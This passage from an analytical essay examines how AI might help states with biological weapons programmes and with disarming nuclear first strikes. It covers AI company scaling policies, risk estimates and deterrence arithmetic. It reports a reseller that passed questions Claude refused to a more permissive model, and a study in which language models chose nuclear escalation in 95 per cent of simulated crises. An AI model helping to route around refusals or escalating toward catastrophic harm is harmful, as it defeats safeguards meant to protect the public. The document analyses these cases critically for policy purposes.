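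Officials have been more consistent about AI's effect on the goals of hostile states. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates it unlikely that AI will fundamentally alter those goals, and highly likely that it will increase the speed and scale at which these states operate. A government that did not want to black out another country in 2024 will not want to just because the attack has become easier, but it might be more tempted to do so in a war it would have fought anyway.

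None of these official forecasts gives a date for a disabling strike of the kind Mitre described. The NCSC's newest projections, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, run to 2028 and concern intrusions. Mitre's "next few years" counted from March 2025 and referred to when the million programmers would arrive, not when they would be used in an attack.

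## A state biological weapons programme assisted by AI

A biological weapon could reach catastrophic scale more easily than a cyberattack, because nobody can recall a contagious disease once it has spread, whereas engineers can repair a power grid. Making one also takes more resources, including laboratories, trained staff and years of work as well as a capable AI model. The Soviet Union showed that a state can supply much of this without any AI.

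### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. The programme lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence and ordered it to stop. Estimates of its peak workforce rely heavily on defectors' accounts and go up to about 60,000 people at several dozen sites.

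That is sixty times the staff of an OC5 operation. Even at $20,000 per person a year, the payroll would have been $1.2 billion, more than RAND's ceiling for an entire OC5 operation. Lack of money is unlikely to stop a large state that wants such a programme.

Secrecy limited Biopreparat. Most of its researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. People who do not know what a project is for cannot easily judge whether it is on course. The secret also got out when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

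A bigger budget did not make the work safe either. In 1979 an accidental release from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Despite this effort, there is no confirmed case of Soviet forces using biological weapons in war.

### Which states have programmes now

Several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, as summarised in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The agencies also warned that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". In its April 2024 report on arms control compliance, the State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological programmes. It also raised concerns about activities in China and Iran, but did not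 conclude that either had such a programme. All four governments deny having biological weapons.

Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until Pasechnik described it, and in 2002 US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had an active one. The current US findings are therefore good reason for concern but not proof, and they do not show that any of these programmes uses AI.

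The AI company Anthropic examined 30 days of activity on its models by people linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. In one case, a reseller gave dozens of researchers, some with ties to military institutions, hidden access to American models. When Anthropic's model Claude refused a question, the reseller's software passed it to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

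In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they had given mostly clerical help. A researcher in a national programme told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. Defensive, civilian and weapons research can also look alike for years, as they did to most of Biopreparat's staff.

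A state that uses a foreign company's model lets that company see part of its work. A government hiding a weapons programme would do better to run a model on its own computers. Company monitoring is therefore more likely to reveal a careless or half-committed programme than a worst-case one.

### An attempt to write a rule about states

In March 2025 Anthropic added state weapons programmes to its policy on catastrophic risks. The new threshold applied to models that could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026, change log). A model that crossed the threshold would need stronger safeguards than the company then had.

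Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, dropped the word "state" and set separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerned help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons concerned models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

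Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold in May. The current text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers AI that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic regards the shortage of such experts as the main obstacle today. A model meets the threshold if a "well-resourced team" could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would "otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, a small number might be hundreds, and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The policy compares this team with one that has only the best AI of 2023.

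The new wording covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old text required far worse. However, a model now has to replace a rare expert, when significant help used to be enough.

Other companies' policies also refer to experts or resources more than to governments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserves its highest level, "Critical", for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole process without people. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers the additional harm that actors with low or medium resources could do with a model's help.

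| Policy | Who gets the help | How much help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with experts | Significant help |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An expert | Enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or does the work alone |
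| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low or medium resources | Enough to add severe harm |

None of these tests measures what a major power would gain. A few million dollars is less than 1 per cent of even the modest Soviet payroll estimated above, so Anthropic's current test fits a small state, or a large one that keeps its project very small. A major power can probably recruit the specialists, so a relevant test would measure how far AI extends what they can do. OpenAI's wording comes closest, but it describes one expert rather than an institution.

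### What Anthropic reports about its models

Anthropic calls the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that its model Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That finding comes close to meeting the threshold that Anthropic had replaced weeks earlier. Under the February text, significant help to a well-resourced team would have met the threshold if the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The June statement did not specify the damage, so it does not prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording tracked the threat better, but any comparison of the company's verdicts over time has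 to account for the different test.

Later assessments were similar. In its August risk report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from novel weapons at "low", with substantial uncertainty, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September it found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty". It released a newer version on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public can use the model as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply to use it as Mythos.

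MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the September verdict depends mostly on tests that people ran. The newest automated test for the threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May. According to the review, the models in the human-run tests failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or a reliable sense of what they did not know. These weaknesses would matter most to a team with no experts. A state programme could leave judgement to its own scientists and use the AI for the work it does well. By August, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks.

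Safeguards on the public version of a model may not stop a state. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A hostile intelligence service would have needed to recruit only one of them, though these figures are not evidence that any government did so.

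A state could also steal the weights and remove the safeguards. For models past the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, which is not designed to stop an OC5 operation. Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as its existing ones. Since May 2025, the security standard behind those protections has not covered the threat from employees who work for a foreign state.

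### The case for the worst case

AI could help a state develop a disease for which no country has a vaccine or treatment. This is the main reason to treat novel weapons separately, since health services prepare for known diseases. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, used a fictional outbreak of this kind in an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The outbreak caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, according to NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, though the death toll was an assumption of the exercise. An extremist group was responsible in the scenario, but a government would have more money and better laboratories.

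AI might also reduce the number of people a programme needs, which would make the programme easier to hide. If one insider in 10,000 were willing to expose it in any given year, a workforce of 60,000 would produce six informants a year, while a workforce of 600 would produce one about every seventeen years. The Soviet Union kept its programme secret for longer than this calculation implies by not telling most of its staff what they were working on. A programme that used AI for research could do the same with far fewer staff.

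A large state already employs people with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing and find hard to write down. People who doubt that AI can help much often point to the need for this skill, but that objection is weak for states. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to make a bomb. This suggests that a determined person can manage more than experts expect, but making explosives is not the same as developing a biological weapon.

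### The case against

A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. A government might try to vaccinate its own population in advance, but it would have to reach tens or hundreds of millions of people without arousing suspicion, and the disease might change enough for the vaccine to fail. An isolated country with few travellers would be at somewhat less risk, though it would still depend on trade.

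Such a weapon is also unlikely to help a state win a war. An army wants effects that it can aim, time and stop, and it could do none of these with an epidemic. Martin considered state interest in biological weapons generally low because of tactical limitations of this kind. Deterrence is a poor motive too, because a government cannot threaten its enemies with a weapon whose existence it denies. A ruler who expected to lose everything might still use such a weapon, and so might a government that wrongly believed it could control the result.

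A state using AI to develop biological weapons would still have to run laboratories, carry out tests and wait for the results. People in biotechnology whom Anthropic consulted for its August risk report thought physical bottlenecks had so far kept AI from speeding up development there by much, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Testing is an even harder problem for a weapons programme, because a state cannot find out how a new disease would spread among people without releasing it. AI predictions might reduce that uncertainty, but a cautious government would want evidence before it risked its survival on them.

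If half of a Soviet-sized workforce of 60,000 did research and AI replaced 90 per cent of those researchers, the programme would still need 33,000 people, most of them to build, operate and guard the sites. A state that wanted one weapon instead of large stockpiles could manage with far fewer, so this objection applies most strongly to a Soviet-style programme.

Finally, the victims might retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. They would first have to establish who was responsible, and an engineered outbreak could look natural. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows that this question can stay open for years. A hostile leader might therefore expect to escape blame. But if several nuclear powers were losing large numbers of people, the leader could not count on all of them to wait for proof before retaliating.

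### Accidents and arms races

The objections about military value and retaliation apply only to a deliberate attack. A state might develop a weapon because it feared that a rival had one, never intend to use it, and still cause a pandemic through a laboratory accident. An accident removes the need for the third of the four links, the decision to use the weapon.

Sverdlovsk is the clearest precedent for an accident, and the Soviet programme is also a precedent for an arms race. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but according to Alibek, Soviet officials assumed that it continued in secret. AI could make such suspicions worse, because a rival's most important progress might be in software, which satellites cannot photograph. Defensive research can also look like preparation for an attack.

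Each additional programme adds to the danger, even if nobody wants a war. Suppose, for illustration, that every programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that starts a pandemic. Over twenty years, one programme would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and five would have about a 10 per cent chance between them. If AI made the work faster and allowed smaller states to start programmes, both the number of programmes and the risk in each could rise.

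RAND built a series of exercises around this combination. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, "Viral Uplift", an accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants had to advise the US government on its response.

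Opinions differed on how much AI changes biological threats. Some regarded it as a "force multiplier" that strengthened dangers governments already knew about, while others considered it a "game changer". Opinions also differed on whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states most likely to misuse them. If a hostile state already has a capable model, restrictions on American companies would do little to stop it, which favours the second approach. But restrictions might still keep other states from catching up.

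The participants also disagreed about what should trigger escalation, how to deter an attack, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Shenk and colleagues found that the participants' advice consistently depended on these judgements. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whether the outbreak was an attack, an accident or natural. The exercises show how informed people might reason in such a crisis, but they are not evidence that one is likely, because RAND chose the scenario.

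Many of the underlying questions remain unanswered. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) draws on five expert workshops to propose a research agenda that covers how AI affects arms races, deterrence and the balance between attack and defence, with particular attention to competition between the United States and China.

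### Estimates of the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a rare numerical estimate of the danger from novel weapons in the hands of well-resourced groups. According to Mowshowitz, it gives each threat actor a 1 to 10 per cent chance of making an attempt and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, the report estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or it escapes.

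Multiplying these figures gives each actor a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 of causing such a catastrophe in a decade. Mowshowitz objects that a large state would be much more likely to make an attempt if it thought it could succeed, and that the last figure is too low given the history of accidents. For a state certain to make an attempt, the range becomes 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. Five such states would have a combined risk of between 0.25 per cent and nearly 10 per cent.

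The upper figure is probably too high for the states that American intelligence suspects, because a state can have a biological programme without trying to build something worse than COVID-19. The calculation still shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether the actor is a typical group or a state already at work. It also assumes that the states act independently, but in an arms race one state's attempt would encourage the others.

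*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records about human-caused epidemics in general. The median expert put the annual chance of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If they stayed constant, these annual risks would add up to about 3 per cent and 14 per cent over ten years.

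Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests showed that an OpenAI model had already done so in April 2025. This error of at least five years does not show whether the experts were also wrong about AI's effect on epidemics.

The institute's figures cover human-caused epidemics and do not separate those caused by states from those caused by terrorist groups. The experts also thought that safeguards on companies' models, together with screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, would bring the annual risk back down to 0.4 per cent. Both measures work best against people who depend on commercial suppliers, and a state with its own models and laboratories could avoid them. The same difficulty affects many measures of the kind that 22 specialists discussed at a January 2026 workshop, which *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological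 Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

### When it could happen

Most of the published time frames describe what AI can do, and only a few concern the use of a weapon.

| Source | Time frame | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | After 2030 in most experts' view; in fact April 2025 | Capability: AI matches top virologists on one test |
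| Anthropic, June 2026 | Already | Capability: significant help to well-resourced groups, without safeguards |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Not yet, with some uncertainty | Capability: replacing rare experts in novel weapons work |
| NTI, 2025 | "Near-term" | Misuse, with an extremist group as the example |
| Anthropic's August report, according to Mowshowitz | 5–20% per decade after a successful attempt | Use or accidental release |
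| Shenk and colleagues, 2026 | No date | A scenario for policy exercises |

None of these sources gives a year for a biological attack by a state. How soon AI capability could lead to harm depends mainly on how much of the physical work a government has already done. A state starting from nothing would need years to build laboratories and train staff, even with excellent AI, but one with an existing programme could start using a new model as soon as it had the weights and the chips to run it. An accident could happen at any time after that.

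## A nuclear first strike without retaliation

Fear of nuclear retaliation gives every government a strong reason not to attack a nuclear power, whether with malware, a disease or an army. A state that could destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons first, and stop the few that survived, would no longer have that reason. No government has ever been confident enough to try this against a rival that could hit back. Some writers think a large lead in AI could give a government that confidence.

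### Second strike and mutual assured destruction

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. This depends less on how many warheads it owns than on how many would survive the attack. When two enemies both have the capability, neither can destroy the other without being destroyed itself, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes it as a condition both superpowers accepted grudgingly and hoped to escape. President Reagan wanted a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union developed an elaborate civil defence programme.

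Nuclear states protect their weapons by burying, moving or hiding them. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks. China has about 620 warheads, and the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's smaller arsenal still deters attack because a handful of warheads could destroy several cities.

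Rivals that can retaliate could also limit the demands of a country that AI had made far richer and better armed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give way on matters Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea have had little more success with North Korea, although their combined economy is a thousand times larger. Winter-Levy said the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power in these cases. Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI did threaten to break deterrence, the states at risk would take dangerous steps to prevent it.

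### Six conditions for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could remove this limit. He says an attacker has to meet six conditions at the same time.

| Condition | Why it has been hard | What AI-assisted research might add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the victim from launching on warning | Many nuclear states plan to fire while enemy missiles are still in the air | Missiles that arrive within about ten minutes; cyberattacks that confuse or delay the warning |
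| Destroy all submarines | They hide under water, and the attacker has to hit them all within minutes | Large fleets of radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones |
| Destroy all mobile launchers | They disperse and keep moving | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy all silos | They survive anything short of a near-direct hit | Faster and more precise missiles |
| Intercept the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
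| Overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' moral reluctance to use these weapons | Fallout would kill tens of millions of people | Precise, low-yield weapons that might kill tens of thousands |

Pimpale argues mainly that cost, not physics, has kept these conditions out of reach. He expects AI to take over most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware, and thinks this could make the hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then pursue all the necessary projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices. The United States has already begun some of these projects. It plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028, and its Golden Dome missile defence programme includes interceptors in space.

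A government can buy satellites and interceptors if they become cheap enough, but money cannot overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale assumes that leaders hold back because of the number of deaths. They may also fear what would follow the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945, and a smaller explosion would not remove that fear. His estimate of tens of thousands of deaths also assumes that the strike works. If even one submarine escaped, both sides could lose millions of people.

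### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Pimpale's data come from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, technicians and launches. He also cites a 2021 study by Edward Felten and colleagues, which gave aerospace manufacturing an AI exposure score of 0.519, higher than about 70 per cent of industries.

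These figures support a large saving but not a tenfold one. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies would still pay their direct costs. Their total spending would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of its present level, making the product two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold cut, direct costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths.

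Pimpale gives some reasons to expect this. Direct costs include office work such as quality control. Many components are expensive mainly because their makers spread the cost of development and testing over a few units. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also carry extra costs for documentation and for staff with security clearances, so the savings on them could be larger than on commercial rockets. He leaves out cheaper robots, which would reduce costs further. The case is plausible for electronics but weaker for propellant, metal and test flights.

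The exposure score is less informative because it measures how closely an industry's work matches what AI can do, not how much money AI would save. Real estate has about the same score, and few people expect house prices to fall by 90%.

Other parts of the argument are extrapolation. Pimpale assumes that AI will improve at mechanical and electrical engineering as fast as it has at programming, and that savings at two launch companies would carry over to submarine-hunting drones and missile defences. He gives no calculation to support the mid-2030s date.

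### The cost-exchange calculation

Strategists use the cost-exchange ratio to compare what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to cancel it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the attacker would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

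The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. The result changes quickly if it takes more.

| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million | Missile, by 10 to 1 |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million | Neither |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 | Interceptor, by 10 to 1 |
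| $100,000 | 10 | $1 million | Neither |
| $100,000 | 20 | $2 million | Missile, by 2 to 1 |

At $100,000 each, interceptors lose their cost advantage once stopping each missile takes ten of them. It could plausibly take twenty, because some interceptors miss and missiles can release decoys, which are often much cheaper than the interceptors they waste. Interceptors in low orbit also circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far away to help.

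A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is also a hundredfold cut, while Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor's price to $1 million, at which the defender would break even only if every interceptor hit.

The calculation also assumes that the missile's price stays fixed, which requires a lasting AI gap. If the rival's own AI halved the cost of its missiles, the break-even point would fall from ten interceptors to five. In 2026, the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at months. A lead that short would probably not keep one side's factories ten times cheaper for years.

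However, a rich state can afford to outspend its rival. If its economy were 15 times as large, it could spend twice as much as its rival and still use a smaller share of its economy. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a missile defence that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. If AI cut that cost to a tenth, it would be about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. Cheap interceptors therefore threaten small nuclear powers more than they threaten Russia or China.

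### Finding every weapon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end deterrence, mainly because an attacker has to solve several very hard problems at once. The hardest is finding submarines, which can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another.

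Pimpale's satellites would look for the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. In clear weather, lasers might also detect submarines down to about 200 metres. He concedes that these methods would locate submarines only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously. Winter-Levy expects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, because most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) similarly argues that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent.

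Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, the Navy could not have been sure of destroying them all.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than human analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. AI trained on such images could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the launchers' owner can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks, drive the launchers faster or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Most of these measures are cheap, and a state could take them without advanced AI.

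An attacker that finds a launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn report modelling by RAND in which an attacker needed three to five submarine-launched nuclear warheads for each launcher, even with a flight time of ten minutes. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States has deployed. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough for each launcher, but the attacker would first have to station them near the target, where the victim could see them.

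An attacker might instead try to cut the links between leaders and their forces. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help a first strike succeed, perhaps by delaying the response while other weapons find their targets. This looks more plausible than it did when he spoke in March 2026, because AI models took over the UK's hardest test network later that year. But nuclear networks are among the best protected, and states build them with several separate backups.

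Even completely disabling the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order them to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure its missiles would launch even if its leaders were dead.

### How complete the strike would have to be

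If China could use all of its 620 warheads, a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 62, and one that destroyed 99 per cent would leave about six. If missile defence then stopped 90 per cent of the 62, about six would get through. Against 1,800 Russian warheads, a strike and a defence that were each 90 per cent effective would let 18 through. Pimpale is therefore right that a good defence allows a less thorough first strike. But a single large submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the results would vary widely around these averages.

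Specialists disagree about whether a first strike that left some enemy weapons intact would have any value. Most academic deterrence theorists think that 10 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still do unbearable damage, so the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy considers the question political rather than technological.

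A state could not rehearse such an attack on the real targets, because sinking a rival's submarines would start a war and testing malware on its command network would look like starting one. It would have to use models of the target, whose accuracy would be limited by its knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani asked whether a president who heard that an AI was 100 per cent certain of the location of every Chinese weapon would believe it and risk the country on it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

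Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast rise in AI capability. The outcome would then depend on whether AI gave one side an advantage faster than the other could adapt. Rivals would notice an ocean full of sensors or thousands of interceptors in orbit, and would have years to respond. Most of Pimpale's projects are similarly visible. Rivals might not notice a sudden improvement in how a state's AI reads the satellite images it already has, but the attacker would still need enough weapons in the right places to use that advantage.

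### What the threatened state could do

Pimpale considers three responses for a state that sees its rival heading for a first-strike capability. It could build more silos, submarines and launchers and raise its alert level. He thinks this would work for a time, but the rival's lower costs would eventually give it the advantage. The state could also try to close the AI gap, for example by sabotaging its rival's training runs, but it would have to act early. Or it could propose a treaty, which he expects the rival to reject because only the weaker side would gain.

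His first response gives too little weight to cheap countermeasures. A state does not need a new silo for each of the attacker's new missiles or satellites if it can make the attacker doubt what the satellites have found. Decoy trucks and nets might well cost less than the systems needed to see through them, even after a tenfold fall in the price of military hardware. Pimpale mentions that rivals would contest one another's satellites, but he treats this as a source of tension rather than an obstacle to the attack. He also does not explain how an attacker could become confident in a plan it had never tested.

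He may be too pessimistic about treaties. The stronger state would also be in danger if its rival put missiles on a hair trigger, so it too could gain from restraint. Geist and Lohn suggest one limited bargain, a verifiable promise to keep weapons capable of a disarming strike at least a certain distance from mobile launchers. Neither side would have to give up its AI.

### Danger before the ability exists

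Developing a first-strike capability could cause a war before the capability worked. A state that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has reason to use its weapons while it still can, or to threaten to. Geist and Lohn argue that AI for tracking launchers would be destabilising if the enemy merely believed it worked, and that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. The state that owned the system might want only extra bargaining power and have no intention of attacking, but its rival could not be sure of that.

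Chinese military researchers already fear this. Stanciuc reports a November 2026 New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, some of which warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15 to 30 minutes down to 90 seconds or less. Their figure is a projection, not a measurement of any American system, but it can still influence policy.

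China has been making its forces harder to destroy. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Many forecasters expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has other reasons to expand, so AI cannot explain all of this. But American planners may respond to the expansion, and the race can continue even if neither side has a working first-strike capability.

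Similar mistakes helped drive the Cold War. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States. Neither gap existed, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that belief in them contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than bombers, so this kind of error is more likely. The article also warns that new missiles that use AI to steer around defences could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

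Some measures that protect a second strike also make accidents more likely. A government can order its forces to launch on warning, let junior commanders fire without further orders, or drive its missile trucks faster. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Launch on warning leaves less time for that kind of judgement.

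### AI in warning and command systems

The American system for detecting missile launches is already partly automatic. The United States is modernising its nuclear command network, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says AI could improve how the network processes and verifies information. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, calls the added risk of a false alarm from AI "likely modest" compared with the risk from existing equipment. AI could combine infrared and radar data with records of earlier launches. But no country has records of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so developers would have to rely on simulations.

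Others at the meeting summarised by the Federation worried about speed. One panellist said that delay can prevent escalation because it gives diplomats time to talk. A faster warning system therefore makes a crisis safer only if leaders use the minutes it saves to check and discuss rather than to act sooner.

Letting AI decide whether to launch would be much more dangerous. According to AI Frontiers, researchers at King's College London found that language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. However, the article considers it unlikely that any leader would hand over such a decision. American law calls for a human to stay involved, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear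 Balance of Terror* argues, however, that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it.

Long argues that Soviet leaders chose Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with the decision to launch. A ruler in the same position today might go further and want an AI trained to make that decision after his death as he would have made it.

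Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, predicts more generally that the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive, the less likely it is to give AI a dangerous role in controlling them. If so, an AI lead could make nuclear war more likely without making a successful first strike more likely, because the leading state's advances would frighten its rival into automating systems it would otherwise have left to people. Horowitz notes that evidence on how militaries will use AI in their nuclear systems is still scarce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) reported in September that the integration of AI into these systems had begun, and called on every nuclear state to review its safeguards.

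### From 2040 to the mid-2030s

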